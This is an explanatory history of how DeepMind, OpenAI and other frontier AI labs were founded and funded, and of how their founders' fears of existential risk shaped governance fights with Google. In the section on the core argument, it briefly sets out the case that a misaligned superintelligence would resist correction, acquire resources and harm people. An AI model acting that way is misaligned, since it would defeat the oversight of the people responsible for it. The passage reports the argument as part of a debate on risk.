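# How frontier AI labs were founded and funded, and the part played by their founders' views on existential risk

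## What are frontier AI labs, and what did people fear before they existed?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known examples, and xAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have also trained models at or near the frontier. Training such a model takes so much computing power that all these labs depend on very large investors or a rich parent firm.

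Several frontier AI labs were founded by people who had already warned that AI might threaten human survival. OpenAI's first co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had both given such warnings in the year or so before the lab's launch in December 2015. In the launch announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues wrote that it was hard to grasp how much good human-level AI might do, or how much harm "if built or used incorrectly". They responded by starting a research institution, which they hoped would be a leading one by the time human-level AI came within reach.

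The founders may have believed that the danger was real and that somebody would build the technology anyway, and so preferred to build it themselves. Talk of danger may also have made the work sound important, and so attracted recruits, donors and press. Both could be true of the same person. To tell these motives apart, we need to look at what founders wrote in private, what they signed and what they did once they had money. It also helps to know what ideas they had heard before then, because many of the first founders and donors had spent time in one small circle of people, active from about 2000.

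### AGI, existential risk and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each lab words the definition differently. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 of "human performance on virtually every intellectual task", while the OpenAI Charter of 2018 refers to economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human minds.

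The usual definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). It is a risk where the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war does not qualify if humanity could recover from it. Bostrom also meant risk in a subjective sense, so the first atomic test counted as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. Similarly, a founder who gives a probability of catastrophe is reporting a belief, and the absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show whether that belief was sincere.

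Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want it to. In the early 2000s, the people who worried about this spoke of "friendly AI".

### Legal forms and money

A nonprofit has no owners. It can pay salaries and even own a company, but it must use its assets for its stated charitable purpose, a duty enforced by state attorneys general in the United States. It cannot sell shares, so it relies mainly on gifts and its own earnings.

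A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders above a minimum holding, not members of the public, can sue if the directors fail to do this. A company limited by guarantee is a British type of company that has no shares. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. Charities and clubs commonly use this form because nobody can buy the company by buying shares.

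Companies that do have shares raise money by selling them. Equity is ownership of part of a company, and in a funding round the company sells new equity to investors at an agreed price. Suppose investors put $100 million into a lab that they and the founders agree is worth $400 million beforehand. The lab's valuation after the round is $500 million, and the new investors own 20% of the lab. If the founders owned everything before, they now own 80%. The lab has received only $100 million in cash. The other $400 million is an estimate of what the existing business is worth, so a valuation is a poor guide to how much a lab has to spend.

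Gifts need similar caution. A pledge is an announced intention to give or invest, while a receipt is money that has arrived. When OpenAI launched, it announced that its funders had "committed" $1 billion, but added in the same sentence that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

### The Singularity Institute and its donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("Singularity" here means a point at which smarter-than-human machines change the world faster than anyone can foresee.) The organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's own account, it first aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that such a machine's values might not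 match human ones, and the Institute moved most of its research to that problem.

The Institute still wanted to build AI, though. According to the Timelines wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff, who told him that their mission was ultimately to make sure that somebody built friendly AI before anybody built the unfriendly kind (Karnofsky 2011). So the idea that people worried about AI should be the first to build it is older than any of the labs. That makes the puzzle much less strange, although it leaves open whether later founders held the idea for the same reasons.

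The Institute was tiny. Its staff put expenses at about $500,000 a year, with Yudkowsky earning around $80,000. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel had started in the winter of 2005–06 by matching other people's donations up to $100,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came later, matching donations up to $125,000 with another donor, Edwin Evans, in the winter of 2010–11. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists almost equal lifetime totals for the two, $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn, though Tallinn's figure includes matching funds and gifts made after 2015. Both men also invested in DeepMind.

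The staff told Karnofsky that a real project to build friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, once they had the groundwork and the team. Less than five years later, OpenAI's backers announced funding of roughly 2,000 times the Institute's annual spending. The circle gave the labs mostly ideas and introductions, plus a few early cheques.

Many of the introductions happened at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the Institute started with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Stanford in 2006. It regularly drew more than 800 people. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists a talk by Bostrom on AI and existential risk in 2006, and talks by Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in August 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. It also lists talks by Tallinn in 2011 and 2012, and a 2012 session with Thiel Fellows, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

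Speaking at the summits is weak evidence that someone feared AGI. Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, other speakers covered longevity and tissue regeneration in mice, and Hassabis spoke about how neuroscience might help to build AGI. But the summits did bring together people who wanted to build AGI, people who worried about it, and Thiel.

### The argument, and the case against it

The core argument for existential risk starts from the possibility that people may one day build a machine that outperforms them at nearly everything, including designing better machines. Its abilities could then grow very quickly, and nothing guarantees that its goals would match people's. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which it calls the orthogonality thesis. The companion claim, instrumental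 convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. If the designers got the goal slightly wrong, the machine could therefore do great harm without malice. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Such a machine would also have a reason to resist correction and probably the means to succeed, so the designers might not get a second attempt.

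The main objection at the time was that this was too early and too vague to act on. A call in May 2011 between Karnofsky, Tallinn and Dario Amodei, a scientist who would co-found Anthropic a decade later, is some of the best evidence of how thoughtful outsiders saw it. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, the transcript edited by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and that a person with a terminal disease does not wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. He compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or it might look quite unlike what anyone imagined, and the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the most likely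 outcome was that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would turn out to be concepts that did not apply. The main disagreement was over how to respond to deep ignorance. Tallinn took it as a reason to try everything, while Karnofsky thought that below some level of understanding one cannot usefully help, and should work on something else.

Karnofsky's second objection, which he and Tallinn discussed by email, was that a very capable AI would not have to act at all. It could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the user without driving the car. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because anybody could connect a trivial program that kept asking it for the best next step and then carried out the answer. Karnofsky thought hooking up Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", although Google had announced a driverless-car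 project seven months earlier. He agreed that a machine which only gave advice would be enormously dangerous, but he worried that a person would use it to take control of the world. That fear differs from Bostrom's and gives people a different reason to found a lab, which is to keep the machine out of the wrong hands.

Amodei, who took part in the call, knew the Institute's argument ten years before Anthropic existed and was unpersuaded by its framework, so he did not simply inherit his later concern from this circle. Karnofsky told the Institute that he accepted many of its most controversial premises, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted its team. He saw few impressive achievements, and the more famous people in AI seemed to him to mostly ignore the Institute's arguments.

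### From *Superintelligence* to Puerto Rico

That neglect ended in 2014 and 2015. In 2002 Bostrom had placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a rough ranking of ways for humanity to go extinct suddenly, behind misused nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Bostrom (2014) devoted a whole book to the subject, *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press. In it he asked whether people could set the initial conditions of an "intelligence explosion" so that they would survive it. In a review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage named Bill Gates and Musk among those who recommended it, and complained that commentators often misdescribed what Bostrom and these admirers believed.

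The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started in 2014, then brought together people who worried about AI and people who were building it. It held a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no press and a rule against sharing anyone's statements without permission. Tallinn helped to pay for it. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the eleven-member organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. On the Sunday afternoon Tallinn, Bostrom, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Legg and Yudkowsky among the panellists. Sutskever is in the group photograph, and eleven months later he was OpenAI's research director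 and Musk was its co-chair.

The conference produced an open letter, which Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, first drafted with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford. More than 5,000 people signed it, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Facebook, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) summarised the letter as arguing for timely research to make AI "more robust and beneficial". Researchers could endorse that goal without expecting AI to kill anyone, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they feared extinction.

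On 15 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which had Musk as an adviser, announced that he was giving $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) wrote that most of the money would go to technical work on AI. The gift was twenty times the Singularity Institute's 2011 budget. The first competition covered about $6 million, and Musk's terms allowed the Future of Life Institute to fund only $2 million of proposals a year, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Amodei, by now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, helped with a first review of the applications, after which Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 of its own. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 projects received money.

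Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the technique of training large networks on data, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That December, OpenAI's founders described deep learning's recent successes in their launch announcement. Most of the first large sum for research on AI risk therefore went to work that was not closely related to the systems the labs were about to build.

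### Main foundings

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2013:** Facebook, now Meta, opens an AI research lab under Yann LeCun.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launch OpenAI.
- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **2023:** Musk founds xAI, Liang Wenfeng founds DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix found Mistral AI in Paris.
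- **2024:** Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy found Safe Superintelligence.
- **2025:** Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launches Thinking Machines Lab.

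## How was DeepMind founded, and what did its founders ask of Google?

DeepMind was the first of these labs. Its founders needed money to build AGI, but anyone rich enough to pay for it would normally expect to own it. OpenAI and Anthropic later faced the same problem. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 in return for money, computing power and a promise of ethical oversight. They then spent about six years trying to turn that promise into a legal structure that Google could not override. Google ended the talks in April 2021.

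### The founders and their fears

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in the autumn of 2010. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis, the chief executive, was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13. He later designed video games, and in 2005 he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence" and won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize. Suleyman had been a friend of Hassabis since school. He joined after a pitch over a game of poker, according to a review on tianpan.co (2026) of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

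On Halloween 2009, Legg lectured on superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. His last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, treated that slide as the climax of the talk.

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg discussed AI timelines and risk in an interview on LessWrong, the blogging site that Yudkowsky had started. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress first, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the timescale. For extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

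Legg's range of 5% to 50% assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, and he did not say how likely that was, so it is not a forecast of the overall chance that AGI would kill everyone. But he also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. So one of DeepMind's founders believed, while he was building the company, that its product might end human life.

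The same interview partly explains why Legg wanted to build AGI anyway. Asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI, he called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he expected abstract analysis of an unknown machine to be very shaky. (Amodei had made a similar complaint to Tallinn in the call of May 2011.) An obvious objection is that people can study a class of designs, and check which are safe, without racing to build one. Legg's reply supports doing experiments much more than it supports starting a company to build AGI.

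He also thought that awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Less than three years later, he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google.

Hassabis's best-known warnings came later. In November 2022 he told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in his field to experimentalists who did not realise that they were holding dangerous material (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, although he thought a worldwide pause would be very hard to enforce, according to the encyclopedia entry *Demis Hassabis*. By then he ran a large part of Google's AI work and risked little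 by making such statements. His requests to Google in 2013 might have lost him the sale, so they are probably better evidence of what he feared.

### The first money

DeepMind's founders struggled to raise money at first because investors wanted to know what the product was. Hassabis found the question prosaic and answered that it was "the most important thing of all time". He needed a backer who already took AGI seriously, and Peter Thiel, who was funding the Singularity Summit, was the obvious candidate. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 summit, and that his lecture there was a pretext to get one minute with Thiel. The invitation came through Legg. When Hassabis met Thiel, he dropped his pitch and talked about chess, particularly the balance between the bishop and the knight.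 Thiel, a keen player, agreed to a second meeting.

The first round raised about £2 million, of which Thiel gave £1.4 million. His reasons seem to have had little to do with the dangers of AI. At the 2009 summit, he had said that his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. He had also been the Singularity Institute's largest donor, so he was funding both people who worried about AGI and people who wanted to build it. A wish for faster progress explains his support for both, since the Institute also hoped to see friendly AI built.

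Jaan Tallinn, who feared an AI disaster, played a smaller part than many histories suggest. He has said that he did not take part in the first round, and that his fund invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the prices reported for the sale, that stake was worth between $4 million and $7 million. Elon Musk invested about $8 million in 2013, and has said he did so to keep an eye on progress in AI. By the time of the sale, DeepMind had at least 50 staff and more than $50 million in funding, according to a source quoted in TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014). Worried investors therefore helped fund DeepMind, but only after the founders had started it with money from someone who wanted AGI sooner.

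Ideas about AGI also shaped whom the founders hired. They asked candidates whether they wanted to "build brains". Legg told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive, and what risks it might pose, to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art. This tested open-mindedness more than caution, since someone thrilled by superintelligence could pass as easily as someone frightened by it.

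DeepMind had no revenue and a ten-year plan to build an AI agent with the thinking power of a rodent. It attracted buyers with a program it showed in 2013, which had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, in some cases better than people.

### The sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Facebook was also in serious talks with DeepMind late that year, but they ended without a deal, and the sources quoted by TheDomains could not explain why. Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but refused to give a price.

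Estimates of the price have risen since. *Agence France-Presse*, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, while Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put it above $500 million. Hodson gave $600 million, and three people familiar with the deal have since said about $650 million, which is close to the £400 million that British papers reported. Hassabis owned 21% of the company, which would be worth about $137 million at a price of $650 million. Hodson thought Hassabis's stock was probably worth somewhat more, at £100 million. Early investors such as Thiel made a return of about 5,000%.

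Accounts differ on whether the founders needed to sell. Hodson wrote that they did not, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Several people familiar with the decision have said that the founders feared for their independence but thought Google's money would keep the company alive and leave them free to do science. The two accounts are compatible, because DeepMind had enough money to survive 2014 but could hardly have paid for AGI by selling games.

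Tallinn thought the founders had accepted less money in exchange for oversight. He told The Guardian in early 2017 that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and that DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, but he added that he had not been privy to the details. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published that February by Legg's old university, USI, reported the opposite. It cited analysts, approached by the Financial Times, who believed that Google had offered better terms than Facebook. The analysts were outsiders, and "better terms" could include things other than price. Tallinn's version has some weight because he was a shareholder and would have lost money on a lower offer, although he also had a reason to want the founders to look principled. I would not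 rely much on either account without the written offers.

There is less doubt about what the founders asked of Google. They wanted to stay in London, run DeepMind separately from Google and have an ethics and safety board. According to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, they also insisted that nobody use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes.

Hodson revealed in 2019 that a contract backed the ethics board. DeepMind and Google had signed this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, before the sale. A person familiar with the transaction told him that it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might be created, and that Google could not take over the intellectual property on its own. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board.

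The founders got this agreement when their bargaining position was strongest, with two rich bidders, cash in the bank and the freedom to refuse. It was a remarkable concession on paper, but it applied to a technology that did not yet exist and that people defined in different ways, so the two sides could disagree about whether the board's power had begun. Hodson describes nothing that gave the founders a say over DeepMind's budget or over the ordinary products Google might make from its research in the meantime. Because the contract was secret, nobody outside could press Google to keep to it.

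### The board at SpaceX

The public learned about the board only because two people told Efrati. For the next three years DeepMind would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had met.

The group that DeepMind's founders had hoped would oversee them met, but the meeting went badly. Mallaby, who described it in the magazine *Colossus* and in his book, places it in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. By December, Musk was co-chair of a rival lab, OpenAI.

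In January 2016, five months after that meeting, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would say anything publicly about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He said the board was internal and for the moment was mostly educating its members, so there was nothing major to announce. If Mallaby's account of the August meeting is right, this description was too positive. A year later, a spokesperson told the paper that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI, who would take a long time to get up to speed.

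In 2015 the people who knew enough about AGI to oversee DeepMind, and had enough standing for Google to listen to them, often had their own plans or investments in AI. Musk, for example, had been an investor in DeepMind until Google bought it, and he became a competitor within months of the meeting. Outsiders without such interests would have been a safer choice, but they knew little about AGI.

Bostrom defended the silence when the Guardian asked him about it. He said the board dealt with long-term questions, so doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly, and he could not think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company bought it. But the founders do not seem to have been content to wait, and after the SpaceX meeting they sought something stronger than a panel of advisers.

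### Project Mario

The founders' campaign to loosen Google's hold on DeepMind was called Project Mario. Mallaby's account is the most detailed, and the board designs and sums of money below come from him unless another source is named. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co, so he probably knows what Hassabis wanted at each stage, but he probably also presents it as Hassabis would prefer. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymous, but Hassabis refused to see him. Ten people familiar with the relationship have separately said that the founders tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference after the sale. All three groups of sources agree that the founders wanted at least partial independence from Google, but they differ more over why.

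In 2015, Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which allowed some units to become companies in their own right. The self-driving car project soon did so, under the name Waymo. Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind, but Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, refused. They argued that AI was too strategic to let go, and that Waymo would have many customers while DeepMind had only Google.

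The founders then proposed a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders. Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for all of DeepMind but would have held only a third of the seats. If DeepMind and Google disagreed, either would have needed at least two of the outsiders' votes for a majority. The board was a much bigger request than an ethics panel, because a board of directors can hire and fire the chief executive, approve the budget and decide what a company sells.

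By 2016 the negotiators had reached a term sheet, a short document that lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contract. The founders' standing had never been higher than after March of that year, when AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul, watched by 280 million people. Hodson counted this sort of publicity among Hassabis's sources of power over his parent company, along with the loyalty of his researchers and the sympathy of Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet. But term sheets usually do not oblige either side to complete the deal, and DeepMind needed new successes to stay famous, so Alphabet could let the talks drag on.

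So the founders looked for money elsewhere. They drew up a plan to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion. His offer matched the total that OpenAI's backers had announced in December 2015, and it gave the founders a believable alternative to Google for the first time since the sale.

The founders' alternative was still weaker than it looked. Hoffman's offer covered a fifth of the target. More importantly, Alphabet was DeepMind's only shareholder and could refuse to sell at any price. The founders' real threat was to resign and start a new lab with as many researchers as would follow. Alphabet had reason to fear this, since it would rather have had indirect access to DeepMind's researchers than see them go to Facebook or Apple. But a new lab would have started without DeepMind's code, its Google computers or, presumably, its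 rights under the Review Agreement. The founders would also have lost money, because part of their payment from the sale depended on their staying. Alphabet later pushed back the date when they could leave with it by two years, according to a source of Hodson's.

In 2017, at a retreat in Scotland, Hassabis and other leaders told the staff that they planned to break away from Google. The announcement may have helped with morale and recruiting, and it made backing down more embarrassing for the founders, but it did not commit Alphabet to anything.

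DeepMind's founders settled on a "global interest company", a category that does not exist in British law. The idea was that a company developing AGI should serve the whole world rather than one owner. Among other ideas, the founders had sought a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. In Britain, this is usually a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares. People familiar with the plans told the Journal that the founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI.

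Under terms discussed in 2018, Alphabet would have supported the new company with $15 billion over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, or roughly four times DeepMind's 2017 loss of £282 million. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone and charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. It had no other customers, so it would have needed Alphabet's money even as an independent company.

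I think this is the main reason why the founders' bargaining power fell short. Their case for leaving was that AGI would be immensely powerful. The stronger that case became, the less sense it made for Alphabet's executives to give AGI away, and the more computing power the founders needed from them. Later figures bear this out. British filings show that DeepMind used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses, apparently over the five years to 2024. If so, Alphabet paid about $1.9 billion a year, more than the 2018 terms would have cost on average, and kept control as well. (The comparison is rough, because by the end of that period DeepMind was also building Google's main AI products.)

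DeepMind had little protection from Google while the talks went on. Suleyman had set up a health division in 2016, with an independent panel to review its work with British hospitals, and had promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. In November 2018, Google announced that it was folding the division into its own new health business. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the partners' consent, so Suleyman's promise may have been kept in a narrow legal sense. The panel's only power was to speak publicly, so it could not stop the transfer. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was window-dressing, after Suleyman scoffed at his request for the powers of a company director. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert,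 disagreed and said that its freedom to speak in public made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

### Safety or control?

Project Mario failed, but the attempt is evidence that the founders' concern about AI's dangers was sincere. If they had talked about danger only to impress investors, they would have had little reason to spend years on lawyers and board designs after selling their shares. The nonprofit structure would also have stopped them from getting rich from AGI by selling the company a second time, although they had already made a great deal of money from the first sale.

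The same plans would have given Hassabis more power. Some people who know him say that safety was always a paramount concern for him, and that he wanted to work independently because he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Either belief would have been a reason to seek independence from Google, so we can't infer from Project Mario which mattered more.

At a dinner in Silicon Valley in about 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed that if OpenAI or DeepMind got close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two teams should then work together so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis turned the offer down. He may have had good reasons, because Google might have forbidden it and he reportedly thought DeepMind's technology was better than OpenAI's. But the proposal addressed the arms race that Legg had worried about in 2011, and accepting it would have meant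 sharing control with a rival. Together with Project Mario, the refusal suggests that Hassabis objected less to a single organisation controlling AGI, if that organisation was DeepMind, than to Google controlling it.

### How the talks ended

Page, the founders' most powerful sympathiser, handed Alphabet to Sundar Pichai in December 2019. The 2018 terms never became a contract. In late April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that talks on a more autonomous structure were over, and the Wall Street Journal reported this a few weeks later. Google had told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense given how much money Google had put in, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. By then DeepMind's annual loss had reached £477 million.

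Hassabis also said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that senior Google executives would fill most of the seats. The board was Google's existing Advanced Technology Review Council. In 2014, the founders had instead asked for oversight by people who could overrule Google.

The fate of the older Ethics Board and its rights over AGI is unclear. In 2019 Hodson's source said that the Review Agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous technology. If the founders had fully believed this, they probably would not have needed Project Mario. In response to the 2021 reports, a DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". That may well have been true, but Alphabet could withdraw the autonomy it had allowed.

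### From merger to chairman

Competition from OpenAI settled DeepMind's place in Google after lawyers had failed to do so. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google, fearing for its search business, declared a "code red". On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. The new unit, Google DeepMind, was to be "a single, focused team" with Hassabis as its chief executive.

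The merger was a promotion for Hassabis, who now directed far more people and computing power than Project Mario could have given him and was responsible for Google's most important products. It also ended any prospect of a separate DeepMind, because nobody could now separate the lab from Google without taking Google's main AI models with it. Hassabis does not seem to have been happy about it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, citing people who had talked to The Information, described tension over the new focus on commercial work and said that he had considered leaving before the merger. Suleyman had already left and co-founded another lab, Inflection.

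The condition about military use did not last either. In 2018, after employees revolted over a defence contract, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google DeepMind develops Gemini, so little seems to remain of the 2014 promise, unless it is read as covering only the old company's technology.

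More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May, a group in London launched a bid for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service instead. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June after arguing against the deal internally for months. Twelve years earlier, the founders had been able to set conditions because they were selling Google their company, whereas the staff could only withhold their labour. That still gave them considerable leverage, because rival labs were eager to hire.

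On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture, so that "this all goes well for humanity".

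If Hassabis meant this, he gave up daily command of the lab just as he thought AGI was about to arrive, which was odd for a man who had spent years trying to make sure that the right people governed it. He may have thought that a chairman could do more about the wider consequences of AGI than a manager who has to ship products every few months. Or he may have been forced to step back. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late that summer, several leading researchers had left, and an engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation.

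Google did not appoint another DeepMind chief executive. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president who reports directly to Pichai. He works in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, which one of them called a "small step" in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

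## Why did OpenAI begin as a nonprofit?

OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with Google for AI researchers without creating another company like it. Sam Altman proposed the lab to Elon Musk in May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, and suggested from the start that "some sort of nonprofit" should hold the technology. Nobody could buy a nonprofit lab as Google had bought DeepMind, and the founders could tell recruits that their work would be for everyone. Altman and Musk also feared AI itself, which explains why they acted but explains much less well why they chose a nonprofit. Musk shared that fear and still preferred, at one point, an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

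Most of the evidence comes from emails that Musk and OpenAI released during their lawsuit over the lab's purpose. The founders wrote them privately, so they are better evidence of motive than speeches are. But each side had reason to release the emails that helped its case.

### What Musk and Altman had said in public

Musk gave his best-known warnings about AI in 2014. In August he called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, in reply to a question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and called for regulatory oversight, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes him comparing it to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure that he can control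 the demon, which "didn't work out". OpenAI was at least Musk's third response to this worry, after his DeepMind shares and his research grants.

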